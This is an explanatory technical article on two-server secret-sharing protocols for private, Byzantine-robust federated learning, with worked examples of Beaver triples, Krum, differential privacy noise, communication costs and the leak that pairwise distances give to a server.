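# Two-server protocols for private and Byzantine-robust model training, and what they cost in communication and differential privacy

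## Background: private updates, hostile workers and two servers

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the phones, hospitals or companies that hold it. Each participant, or worker (many papers say client), trains on its own data and sends back a change to the model, and a central server merges the changes. Google uses the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard and WeBank uses it for credit-risk models, according to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020). The change that a worker sends can reveal the data behind it, and a worker that wants to damage the model can send anything. Two-server protocols try to deal with both problems. Each worker splits its contribution into two random-looking halves and sends them to two servers under separate control, which work together to reject or limit harmful contributions that neither can read.

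### One round of training

In each round, the server sends the current model, a list of d numbers, to n workers. Worker i computes an update xᵢ, also a list of d numbers. In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, the update is the gradient of the model's error on one batch of the worker's data, which is the direction in which the error grows fastest. In FedAvg, the worker takes several training steps locally and sends the difference between its new model and the old one. The server averages the updates, z = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, moves the model by a multiple of z, and starts the next round. FedAvg usually gives more weight to workers with more data, but this doesn't affect what follows.

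A worker's update is computed from its private data and often fails to hide that data. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes the simplest leak. It occurs in a network whose first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive. If only one training example x activates a neuron, the gradient for that neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is c, for some number c. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns x exactly. For example, if x = (0.2, 0.9) and c = −0.5, the update contains (−0.1, −0.45) and −0.5, and the division gives (0.2, 0.9).

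In a larger batch, several examples activate the same neuron and their gradients mix, which used to limit the attack. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi subtract each recovered example from the gradient, which leaves other neurons with only one example that the attacker can recover and subtract in turn. Their attack recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 without changing anything in the training. The result holds for one FedSGD round and for networks with the first layer just described, so it doesn't carry over directly to every architecture. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists other attacks that work on large batches, on text, and on leakage that builds up over several rounds.

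The second weakness is that a single Byzantine worker, meaning one that may send anything, can make any fixed weighted sum of the updates equal any vector U it chooses. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. For a plain average of n updates, the worker sends n·U minus the sum of the other workers' updates. If four honest workers send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for some parameter, and a fifth wants the average to be −10, it sends −50.8, because (0.8 − 50.8)/5 = −10. To hit U exactly, the attacker must know the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. Without that knowledge, it can still do most of the damage by sending a very large number.

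### Why the two repairs conflict

A server that receives −50.8 alongside four values between 0.1 and 0.3 can discard it as an outlier. Robust aggregation rules apply this idea in place of the plain average. Most compare the workers' updates with one another and drop or outvote the outliers. Their designers mostly left privacy aside, and *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes that such rules typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates.

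Input privacy rules out that access, because it requires that no party learn more about a worker's update than the protocol's stated output reveals. The usual way to achieve it with one server is secure aggregation, in which pairs of workers add random masks to their updates that cancel in the total. The server then sees only the total and cannot pick out the −50.8, so hiding the updates more completely also protects the attacker. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020) wrote in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* that researchers had rarely studied input privacy and Byzantine robustness together, and proposed using two servers to provide both.

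### Splitting numbers between two servers

The protocols use additive secret sharing. All arithmetic is on integers modulo a fixed number L, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by L at each step. Real systems use a power of two for L, such as 2⁶⁴. Workers first convert their decimal numbers to integers by scaling and rounding. The upper half of the range represents negative numbers, so if L = 64, then 61 represents −3.

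To share a value x, a worker draws a uniformly random integer r between 0 and L − 1, then sends r to server S1 and x − r modulo L to server S2. Each share alone is uniformly random whatever x is, so it reveals nothing about x, even to a server with unlimited computing power. Adding the two shares modulo L recovers x.

Suppose that all arithmetic is modulo 64. One worker holds 5 and sends 41 to S1 and 28 to S2, because 41 + 28 = 69, which is 5 modulo 64. Another holds −3 and sends 50 to S1 and 11 to S2, because 50 + 11 = 61, which is −3 modulo 64. S1 adds the numbers it received and gets 41 + 50 = 91, which is 27 modulo 64. S2 gets 28 + 11 = 39. The servers have not communicated so far. S2 then sends its 39 to S1, which computes 27 + 39 = 66, or 2 modulo 64, the correct total of 5 and −3. Adding a thousand updates works the same way, and multiplying by a public constant also needs no communication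 between the servers.

Products are harder, because x·y mixes S1's shares with S2's. The standard method uses a Beaver triple, three numbers a, b and c = ab that are random, unrelated to the data, and already shared between the servers. Nobody may know a or b in full. To multiply x = 5 by y = 7 modulo 64, the servers might start from these shares:

| Value | S1's share | S2's share |
|---|---|---|
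| x = 5 | 41 | 28 |
| y = 7 | 60 | 11 |
| a = 12 | 50 | 26 |
| b = 30 | 9 | 21 |
| c = 12 · 30 = 360, which leaves 40 | 51 | 53 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x and sends the result to the other. S1 sends 55 and S2 sends 2, so both learn that x − a = 57. They exchange 51 and 54 in the same way and learn that y − b = 41. These two numbers are safe to reveal because a and b are random and neither server knows them.

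Now the servers use the identity xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b). Each server computes its own part of the first three terms from its shares, and S1 alone adds the last, which is public to both:

- S1: 51 + 57·9 + 41·50 + 57·41 = 4951, which leaves 23.
- S2: 53 + 57·21 + 41·26 = 2316, which leaves 12.

The new shares 23 and 12 add up to 35, which is 5 times 7, and neither server has seen 5, 7 or 35. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that each server sends two numbers per multiplication. The servers must use a fresh triple for each multiplication. If they masked two values x and x′ with the same a, subtracting the two public differences would reveal x − x′.

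Comparisons need even more communication than products. The top bit of a number shows whether it is negative, but the top bit of a sum depends on carries from the lower bits of both shares, so the servers have to work through the bits together. The communication a robust rule needs under secret sharing therefore depends heavily on how many products and comparisons it contains.

### The robust rules

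Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in 2017. It picks the update closest to its neighbours. If there are n workers and the rule should withstand f Byzantine ones, the score of worker i is the sum of squared distances ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² from its update to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The server adopts the update with the lowest score. Suppose n = 7 and f = 2, five honest workers send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and two hostile workers both send 9. Each score then covers three neighbours. The update 1.2 scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. Each 9 scores about 117, because its three nearest neighbours are the other 9 and two honest updates.

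If the score covered all updates instead of only near neighbours, one hostile worker could move the centre of the group far away, and a second could send exactly that centre and be selected. Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for 2f + 2 < n, provided that honest updates scatter little compared with the length of the true gradient. This condition on scatter gets harder to meet as training converges and the gradient shrinks.

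Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates so that less of the workers' computation is wasted. In the version that He and colleagues use, the server computes the scores once and keeps the m updates with the lowest scores. In the 2017 paper's version, the server selects the lowest-scoring update, removes it from the pool, and rescores the rest before selecting the next. That paper left open whether scoring only once gives the same guarantee.

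The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the workers' values at each of the d positions. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed it together with the trimmed mean, which discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values at each position and averages the rest. A hostile minority can't push the median outside the range of the honest values, but it can still push it in the wrong direction. In a toy case from *Fall of Empires* (2019), honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two hostile ones send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, add that the median's worst-case error grows with the square root of d, which is a serious problem when d is in the millions.

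A norm bound is the simplest rule. The servers publish a limit μ on the Euclidean length of an update (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates), reject longer updates, and average the rest. If f of n accepted updates are hostile, they can shift the average by at most 2fμ/n compared with any updates those workers might honestly have sent. The hostile workers can still choose any direction for their updates. Because the servers compute the squared length modulo L, a long update can also pass the check. With L = 64, an update with one coordinate of 8 and zeros elsewhere has squared length 64, which is 0 modulo 64, so it passes any norm bound. Rathee and colleagues therefore pair the norm bound with a limit on each coordinate, chosen so that the sum of squares can't exceed the modulus. The servers can check the length with Beaver triples, or the worker can prove it, as in Prio and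 PINE.

FLTrust drops the assumption that most workers are honest. The server holds a small clean dataset, which Cao and colleagues call the root dataset, and computes a reference update x₀ from it each round. Worker i's trust score is the cosine of the angle between xᵢ and x₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of x₀ and takes the average weighted by trust score. Because of the rescaling, a worker gains no influence by sending a longer update.

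In the 2020 tests on a handwritten-digit task, an attack tailored to Krum raised the error of a Krum-trained model from 0.10 to 0.90. FLTrust kept the error at 0.04 with 60% of workers hostile and a root dataset of fewer than 100 examples, but somebody has to collect that dataset, and it must resemble the workers' data. Later work has not settled which rule is best. Rathee and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no defence stops every poisoning attack, and *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* reports in 2026 that some rules still degrade when workers hold different kinds of data. A private protocol that computes a robust rule exactly has the same limits as the rule.

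### What the servers may do

A semi-honest server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from every message it receives. A malicious server may also send wrong values, drop workers or stop early. Protocols built for semi-honest servers can fail badly against malicious ones, because a server may learn something about the hidden inputs by altering a message and watching how the other server responds. Protocols also differ in what they guarantee against a malicious server. The protocol of Rathee and colleagues keeps honest workers' updates private when one server cheats, but doesn't guarantee that the resulting total is correct.

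Two-server protocols rely on the assumption that S1 and S2 don't collude, meaning that they don't share their private views with each other. If they do, they can add their shares and read every update, and no worker can detect it. Rathee and colleagues concede that this is in theory a weaker foundation than the hard mathematical problems that single-server designs rely on, but argue that it leads to much more practical systems. They cite its use in Firefox's usage statistics and in the analytics for COVID-19 exposure notifications. In practice, whether the assumption holds depends on the institutions that run the servers, their contracts and their incentives.

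Workers can also collude with a server. Zhu and colleagues assume they don't, whereas Rathee and colleagues allow one corrupt server to collude with any number of hostile workers. Even a perfect protocol can't keep a worker's update private if the attacker controls all the other workers, because the attacker can subtract their updates from the published total.

### What the output still reveals

That last case shows why input privacy isn't enough by itself. It hides the inputs but doesn't limit what an observer can learn from the published average or the finished model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi cite earlier findings that secure aggregation alone doesn't stop membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. According to *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026), a line of secure-aggregation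 work leaves the published total unprotected.

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what the output reveals. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With a small ε, the output looks nearly the same whether or not that person took part, so an observer can conclude little about them. δ is a small allowance for failure, such as 10⁻⁵. "One person's data" may mean a single training record or everything a worker holds, and the second definition gives much stronger protection. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) lists differential privacy among the mechanisms that practical federated algorithms must often include.

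Making an average of updates differentially private takes two steps. Clipping first shortens every update longer than C to length C, so that xᵢ becomes xᵢ · min(1, C/‖xᵢ‖). Replacing one worker's update can then change the sum by at most 2C, which is called the sensitivity. The Gaussian mechanism then adds independent normal noise to every coordinate of the sum. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of σ = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 19.4C per round. Each further round reveals more about the same data and weakens the guarantee, so a long training run needs more noise or a larger ε.

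Clipping and a norm bound both limit the size of an update. An honest worker clips its own update to protect its privacy, and the servers enforce a norm bound because a Byzantine worker will skip the clipping.

Whom a worker has to trust depends on who adds the noise. In central differential privacy, the party that computes the sum sees every update and adds noise once, with standard deviation σ = 19.4C, before publishing the result. With 1,000 workers, the noise in the average is then about 0.02C per coordinate. In local differential privacy, each worker adds enough noise to protect its update from all recipients, even if S1 and S2 pool their shares. Every worker must then add noise of 19.4C. Because independent noise partly cancels, the noise in the average of 1,000 workers is about 0.6C per coordinate, which is √1000 ≈ 32 times the central figure.

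Distributed differential privacy aims to match the accuracy of central differential privacy without a trusted party. Each of the 1,000 workers adds noise with standard deviation σ/√1000, which is too little to protect its update alone. Secret sharing reveals only the total, in which the noise adds up to standard deviation σ. This protection requires that the two servers don't collude, since they could pool their shares and recover each update with only that worker's small noise. It also requires the workers to add their noise. If f of the n workers are hostile, they can leave theirs out, so each honest worker has to add noise with standard deviation σ/√(n − f) to make up for it.

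### Four costs

The uplink, the traffic from a worker to the servers, is usually the bottleneck, because phones upload slowly and servers have fast links. Sending a full share to each server doubles the uplink. For a model of 1.2 million parameters at four bytes each, a worker uploads 9.6 MB instead of 4.8 MB. The worker can avoid most of this increase by sending S1 a 16-byte random seed, which S1 expands into its share, so that only S2 receives a full-length vector. Proofs, noise and larger integers can increase the uplink again.

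Server-to-server traffic grows with the number of multiplications and comparisons. A norm check on a 1.2-million-parameter update takes 1.2 million multiplications, so with 64-bit integers and ordinary triples, each server sends about 19 MB per worker, or 1.9 GB for 100 workers. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, which means 4,950 distances for 100 workers. If the servers compute each distance separately, each server sends about 95 GB per round.

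Precomputation produces the triples before the data arrive, and papers that assume the triples exist leave it out of their headline figures. The servers can make triples with oblivious transfer, in which one party picks one of two messages without the other learning which. By the formula in *ELSA*, this takes about 3 kB of traffic per 64-bit triple, roughly 100 times the traffic of using the triple. Newer methods of generating triples send far less data but need far more computation. *ELSA* instead has the workers supply the triples, which moves the traffic to the uplink and requires the servers to check the triples.

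The number of rounds in a protocol is the number of times one party has to wait for another's message. A server can send millions of Beaver openings in a single message, so independent multiplications can share one round, while comparisons usually need several in a row. Between two data centres, these rounds add milliseconds. But a phone that must answer a second message from the servers may have lost its connection by then. Protocols in which each worker sends once and takes no further part avoid this problem.

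## He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2020): revealing only the distances between updates

In the protocol that He and colleagues published in June 2020 and revised that October, each worker sends only one message to each server per round. Krum and many other robust rules need only the distances between updates, so the servers compute those distances from secret shares of the updates and reveal them only to S2. S2 uses the distances to decide which updates to trust, and S1 learns only the combined result. S2 sorts and compares the distances as ordinary numbers, which avoids doing these slow operations under secret sharing. However, S2 learns the distance between every pair of workers' updates, so the protocol's privacy depends on how much S2 can infer from these distances.

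### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 is private but not robust. It computes a sum for every coordinate, as in the previous section's example with 5 and −3, and S1 uses the total to update the model.

Algorithm 2 puts a robust rule in the middle:

1. Each worker splits its update into two shares and sends one to each server.
2. For every pair of workers i and j, each server subtracts its share of xⱼ from its share of xᵢ. The servers then square each coordinate of the hidden difference with the help of precomputed random numbers, and add up the squares. Each server now holds a share of the squared distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖².
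3. S1 sends its shares of the distances to S2. S2 adds its own and has all n(n − 1)/2 squared distances in the clear.
4. S2 runs the robust rule on the distances and gets a weight pᵢ for each worker. It splits the weights into shares and sends one share of each to S1.
5. The servers multiply the shared weights by the shared updates and add up the products. S2 sends its share of the total to S1, which obtains z = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ and updates the public model.

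S2 hides the weights from S1 because S1 would learn from them whose update it is looking at. If a worker drops out before both its shares arrive, the servers continue without it. Dropouts are harder to handle in single-server secure aggregation, because the masks that the missing worker shared with others no longer cancel.

Any rule that turns distances into weights fits step 4. Krum gives weight 1 to one worker and 0 to the rest, and Multi-Krum gives equal weights to several. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, fits too, although it is usually not one of the updates. The standard way to find it starts from a weighted average y = Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ, with weights that add up to 1, and improves the weights using the distances from y to the updates. S2 can get these without seeing y, because

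‖xᵢ − y‖² = Σⱼ pⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − ½ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼpₖ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖².

Even FLTrust could run this way if the servers added the reference update and an all-zero vector as two extra "workers". The distances among xᵢ, the reference and zero determine the angle that FLTrust needs. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean can't run this way because they compare workers' values position by position, and the distances between whole updates don't contain that information.

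### Krum on five hidden updates

Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters, and Krum should withstand one hostile worker (n = 5, f = 1). Krum then scores each update using its distances to the two nearest other updates. Four workers send sensible updates and the fifth sends (10, −10).

| Worker | Update | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
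| 1 | (1, 1) | – | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 202 | 0.06 |
| 2 | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.05 | – | 0.25 | 0.02 | 196.25 | 0.07 |
| 3 | (0.9, 1.3) | 0.10 | 0.25 | – | 0.13 | 210.5 | 0.23 |
| 4 | (1.1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | – | 200.21 | 0.03 |
| 5 | (10, −10) | 202 | 196.25 | 210.5 | 200.21 | – | 396.46 |

The fourth worker has the best score, 0.03, so the weights are (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) and z is (1.1, 1). The plain average would have been (2.84, −1.16), which would have moved the second parameter the wrong way.

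S2 sees this table without its second column. The first coordinates of workers 1 and 2 illustrate how the servers compute what S2 sees. Multiplying all updates by 10 makes them whole numbers, and the arithmetic is modulo 65,536. Worker 1 holds 10 and might send 40,000 to S1 and 25,546 to S2. Worker 2 holds 12 and might send 21,000 to S1 and 44,548 to S2. Each server subtracts worker 2's share from worker 1's, which gives S1 19,000 and S2 46,534. These are shares of 10 − 12 = −2.

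Squaring needs fewer shared values than a general product. The servers hold shares of a random number a and of a², and use e² = (e − a)² + 2(e − a)·a + a², where e is the hidden difference. In this example, a is 5,000, with shares 61,000 and 9,536, and the shares of a² are 12,345 and 18,439. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of e and sends the other the result, which is 23,536 from S1 and 36,998 from S2. Both add the two results and learn that e − a is −5,002. S1 then computes 24,829 as its share of e², and S2 computes 40,711. These add up to 65,540, which is 4 modulo 65,536, the square of −2. The second coordinates, 10 and 9, contribute 1 in the same way. The total is 5, which divided by 10² gives the 0.05 in the table.

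By the end, S1 has random-looking shares, some masked differences, one share of each weight and the vector (1.1, 1), but it doesn't know which worker sent that vector. S2 has its own random-looking shares, the same masked differences, the ten distances and the weights. If S1 publishes the new model, as federated learning requires, S2 can work out z from the change in the model. Since S2 knows that worker 4 had weight 1, it then knows worker 4's whole update.

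That last step does not depend on the distances and would happen with any protocol in which one server learns which worker Krum picked. A plain average mixes a worker's update with all the others, but Krum publishes a single update unchanged. The gradient-inversion attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi needs such an update, computed on one batch, and a network with the right kind of first layer. Multi-Krum is safer here because it mixes several updates.

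### The exactness lemma and the two privacy theorems

He and colleagues prove that, whatever the Byzantine workers send, Algorithm 2 returns the same z that the robust rule would return if one trusted server ran it on the plain updates. Krum's guarantees and weaknesses therefore both carry over.

Theorem I concerns S1. For every worker i and every possible update x,

Pr[xᵢ = x | everything S1 receives] = Pr[xᵢ = x | z].

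Someone who already knows the published result learns nothing more about any update from S1's messages, because S1's shares and the masked differences are uniformly random whatever the updates are. Only the last message, S2's share of the total, depends on the updates, and S1 could have computed it by subtracting its own share from z.

Theorem II is the same statement for S2, with the distances in place of z:

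Pr[xᵢ = x | everything S2 receives] = Pr[xᵢ = x | all squared distances].

S2 can compute S1's share of a distance by subtracting its own share from the distance, and it computes the weights from the distances, so neither gives it any further information. The abstract claims input privacy. The protocol provides this against S1, but against S2 only if the table of distances counts as part of the output that S2 may see.

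Both theorems assume that the servers follow the protocol, that they don't pool their views, and that fresh random numbers for the multiplications are ready before the round begins. The semi-honest assumption matters because S2 chooses the weights alone. A dishonest S2 could give weight 1 to worker 1 and 0 to everyone else, then work out worker 1's update from the new model. S1 holds only a share of the weights and couldn't tell this from a normal run of Krum.

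*PVBRF-ID* (2026) describes a two-server system that trains an intrusion detector for oilfield companies' networks. In its October 2026 test, an attacker who saw the plain updates estimated the mix of attack types at each site with a rank correlation of 0.81. With only one server's shares, the correlation was 0.00 ± 0.06, and with both servers' shares it returned to the plaintext level. A single uniformly random share has to give a correlation near zero, so the test checks the code more than it adds evidence about the theory. It also illustrates that privacy depends on the servers not colluding.

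### Why the shares have to be integers

In an appendix, He and colleagues share real numbers directly. For a value x between −B and B, the worker draws a random real number r from the same range, sends r to one server, and sends x − r to the other, shifted by 2B if needed to bring it back into the range. Each share is uniformly random, so the privacy is perfect. The scheme supports addition but not multiplication.

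Algorithm 2 can't run on these shares, because the servers multiply shares by public masked differences in every step of the distance computation, and this can introduce an error that reducing modulo 2B doesn't remove. For example, if B = 1 and x = 0.5, the shares could be −0.8 and −0.7. They add up to −1.5, and adding 2 gives 0.5. If each server multiplies its share by 0.5, a number both know, they get −0.4 and −0.35, which add up to −0.75 instead of 0.25. Adding a multiple of 2 can't correct this, because multiplying by 0.5 turned the original error of 2 into 1. In general, the error is 2B times the multiplier, so it disappears modulo 2B only if the multiplier is a whole number.

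Integers modulo L solve this, since L times an integer is always a multiple of L, but they take more space. If workers keep 16 binary digits after the point, a squared distance has 32. A 64-bit integer then has 32 bits left for the whole part, enough for squared distances up to about 4.3 billion, but a 32-bit integer has none left, so any squared distance of 1 or more wraps around. Keeping only 8 digits after the point would make room in 32 bits, but it would round every coordinate to the nearest 1/256, and many gradient entries are smaller than that.

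The exactness lemma also needs care when the arithmetic wraps. Suppose a hostile worker takes a sensible update and adds 2⁶³ to one of its 64-bit integer coordinates. If that coordinate originally differed from another worker's by δ, the difference becomes δ + 2⁶³, whose square is δ² + 2⁶⁴δ + 2¹²⁶. The last two terms are multiples of 2⁶⁴, so the square is still δ² modulo 2⁶⁴. All the distances are therefore unchanged, and Krum may well choose this update, although one of its coordinates is wrong by 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion, after scaling. S1 would detect an error that large and could undo this particular attack by ignoring the top bit. Ruling out every such wrap requires a limit on each coordinate, like the one Rathee and colleagues pair with their norm bound, but Algorithm 2 doesn't enforce one.

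### What the traffic adds up to

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi timed the training of a network with 1.2 million parameters on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using five workers, all on one machine. They compared an ordinary single server with Algorithm 1 and with Algorithm 2 running Krum. Because messages within one machine take almost no time, they also calculated communication times for assumed links of 100 Mbps between workers and servers and 1 Gbps between the two servers. They judged the overhead to be small for privacy and moderate for robustness, and they put the uplink time within a factor of two of that for training without privacy.

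The factor of two is right for the real-valued shares of the appendix at 32 bits each. For integers that the servers can multiply, it depends on how the worker sends them:

| What one worker uploads | Size | Time at 100 Mbps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain update, 32-bit numbers | 4.8 MB | 0.38 s |
| Two 32-bit shares | 9.6 MB | 0.77 s |
| Two 64-bit shares | 19.2 MB | 1.54 s |
| One 64-bit share and a 16-byte seed | 9.6 MB | 0.77 s |

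Sending two full 64-bit shares makes the upload four times the size of the plain one. Replacing one share with a seed reduces that to twice the size, to within 16 bytes, so the claim holds only if the seed is used.

Traffic between the servers is a bigger problem for the design, though five workers are too few to show it, because the work in step 2 grows with the number of pairs of workers. For each squaring, each server sends one 64-bit number, half of what an ordinary Beaver multiplication takes. With 100 workers, this halves the previous section's 95 GB to 47.5 GB in each direction, which still takes more than six minutes to send over a 1 Gbps link in every round of training.

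Most of this is avoidable. The servers can mask each worker's update once and use the masked version in every distance. Write the updates as the rows of a matrix X with n rows and d columns. The servers prepare shares of a random matrix A of the same shape and of the product AAᵀ, which together make a matrix version of a Beaver triple. They open E = X − A, which is one masked number per worker and parameter, and then compute shares of

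XXᵀ = EEᵀ + EAᵀ + AEᵀ + AAᵀ.

The squared distance between updates xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢ·xᵢ + xⱼ·xⱼ − 2xᵢ·xⱼ, and the entry of XXᵀ in row i and column j is xᵢ·xⱼ. Each server combines its shares of XXᵀ into shares of the distances before S1 sends anything to S2. If S1 sent its shares of XXᵀ instead, S2 would also learn the length of every update and the angle between any two.

| Workers | Pairs | Each server sends, one opening per pair | Each server sends, one opening per worker |
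|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 96 MB (0.8 s at 1 Gbps) | 48 MB (0.4 s) |
| 100 | 4,950 | 47.5 GB (380 s) | 0.96 GB (7.7 s) |

The weighted sum in step 5 can reuse the masked updates with one more set of precomputed values, so it adds little communication beyond the 9.6 MB share of z that S2 sends to S1. With the matrix version, the online part of the protocol is practical for a hundred workers and two well-connected data centres.

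None of these figures includes generating the random triples, which He and colleagues assume are ready. With oblivious transfer, preparing a general multiplication takes about 3 kB of communication. A squaring takes about half that, because it involves one product of the two servers' secrets instead of two. The five workers in the test need 12 million squarings per round, or some 18 GB of preparation, while their uploads total 96 MB with full 64-bit shares. For 100 workers, the preparation is about 9 TB per round. The matrix version doesn't reduce this, because somebody still has to compute AAᵀ without either server knowing A. A deployment would need one of the newer methods of generating triples or a trusted party to supply them.

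### What S2 can work out from the distances

He and colleagues acknowledge that the distances leak some information, but argue that it is marginal for high-dimensional neural networks. Applying the same shift, rotation or reordering of coordinates to every update leaves the distances unchanged, so infinitely many sets of updates fit the same table and S2 can't tell which is the true one. The number of distances partly supports their argument, since with 100 workers and 1.2 million parameters, S2 receives 4,950 distances between updates that contain 120 million unknown values.

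Even so, S2 can see which workers send similar updates in every round. If the workers are hospitals, it may learn which of them treat similar patients. It is uncertain how much this reveals in practice. In its intrusion-detection experiments, *PVBRF-ID* reports that an attack based on the similarity of whole updates was weak, with a correlation of 0.24 under plain averaging and about 0.03 under Multi-Krum. This result gives the 2020 argument some support, but it comes from only one application.

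The invariance argument fails once S2 knows some of the updates. Suppose it knows u₀ and u₁ and wants x. It has both squared distances, D₀ = ‖x − u₀‖² and D₁ = ‖x − u₁‖². Written out, each contains the term ‖x‖², and subtracting one from the other removes it:

2(u₁ − u₀)·x = D₀ − D₁ + ‖u₁‖² − ‖u₀‖².

S2 knows everything on the right-hand side, so this is a linear equation in the coordinates of x. Each further known update gives another, so d + 1 known updates give d equations for d unknowns. If the known updates are in general position, meaning that they don't all lie in some lower-dimensional plane, the equations have exactly one solution, which is x. The known updates therefore remove the ambiguity about rotation and shift that would otherwise help hide x.

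The five-worker example has d = 2, so three known updates suffice. S2 already knows worker 4's update, (1.1, 1), because Krum published it. Suppose workers 1 and 2 also tell S2 their updates, (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.9). Worker 3's squared distances to workers 4, 1 and 2 are 0.13, 0.10 and 0.25. Subtracting worker 1's distance equation from worker 4's gives −0.2a = 0.13 − 0.10 + 2 − 2.21 = −0.18, so a = 0.9. Subtracting worker 2's from worker 4's gives 0.2a − 0.2b = 0.13 − 0.25 + 2.25 − 2.21 = −0.08, so b = 1.3. S2 now knows that worker 3 sent (0.9, 1.3). Workers 1 and 2 followed the protocol and only had to share their own updates with S2 privately.

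This attack is older than federated learning. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, studied databases whose owner publishes the records after applying a secret rotation, which preserves all distances. They credit Turgay and colleagues with the case where only the table of similarities is public and the attacker knows one more record than there are dimensions. The same attack applies to Algorithm 2, with updates in place of records.

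They also showed that an attacker can estimate a record closely with fewer known records. On a real dataset with 16 dimensions, four known records were enough to estimate an unknown one with less than 7% error, with a probability above 0.8. The attacker in that test picks the record it can estimate best, and four is a large share of 16 dimensions. The result matters more for small models, such as a logistic regression on a few dozen features, than for large networks. For a network with 1.2 million parameters, S2 would need to know 1,200,001 updates from one round to recover another one in full. If it knows 99 of 100 updates, the distances determine the last update along only 98 of 1.2 million directions, plus the length of the remainder.

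But colluding workers can choose which directions those are. Suppose one sends the all-zero update and another sends an update with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. The equation becomes 2xₖ = D₀ − D₁ + 1, and S2 learns coordinate k of every honest worker's update exactly. In the example, the squared distance from (1.1, 1) is 2.21 to the zero update and 1.21 to (0, 1), which gives 2xₖ = 2 and the correct second coordinate, 1. Krum will probably discard both updates, but S2 will already have the distances. Even a few coordinates can matter a lot, because the last layer of a classifier usually has one bias per class, and the attacker in *PVBRF-ID* reached a correlation of 0.81 by reading the output biases. With ten classes, eleven colluding workers would let S2 learn all ten biases of every honest worker in each round, however many parameters the rest of the network has.

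The same trick works for any direction. If the second worker sends the gradient that a particular medical record would produce, S2 learns the inner product of that gradient with each hospital's update, which is a clue to whether the record was in the hospital's data. The argument from high dimension assumes an attacker who wants to know everything about an update, but a realistic attacker often wants to know only one thing, such as whether a particular record was used.

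He and colleagues describe the protocol as tolerating collusion between a server and workers, but their setup also assumes that the servers have no incentive to collude with workers, perhaps because they would face a large penalty if found out. The protocol does tolerate collusion by S1, which has only z to combine with what the workers tell it, but it needs the assumption for S2. That is a strong assumption for a service open to the public, where the operator of S2 could enrol a dozen phones of its own without anyone else's help. It is easier to believe in a consortium of ten hospitals that know each other and sign contracts.

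He and colleagues also sketch a variant in which a third server helps to hide the distances, but this adds traffic. Other researchers accepted the leak. In *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), which uses a single server, the workers compute the pairwise distances on shares of each other's updates, and the server reconstructs them and removes the outliers. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) takes the same approach with less communication. It reveals only the distances between whole updates to the server, because distances between separate pieces of the updates would reveal more. The equation above works on whole updates, so it still applies. In *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (June 2025), the central party still reconstructs all the distances to find each update's nearest neighbours.

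*PriRoAgg* (2024) defines a standard under which a protocol may reveal only a sum over all workers, and classes both of the earlier single-server schemes as violations because the curious server sees the distances. *P²RAG* (2026) describes two servers that search a private collection of documents, each stored as a vector, for those nearest to a user's query. The protocol hides the distances from the user, since a user who has them all can recover the data. That user is in the same position as a colluding worker, who can choose any point and learn how far every other point lies from it.

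A partial fix is to scale the distances by a secret factor, which keeps their order and therefore Krum's choice. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) do this in *PRoVeFL*, with two or more servers and encrypted updates. Every update is multiplied by the same random number r, which no single server knows, and for Krum the servers decrypt only squared differences multiplied by r². The ratios between the decrypted values remain visible, and one known true value is enough to compute r. Kasyap and colleagues point out that a worker who colludes with a server can divide a masked value by the true one to obtain r, and with it everyone else's intermediate values.

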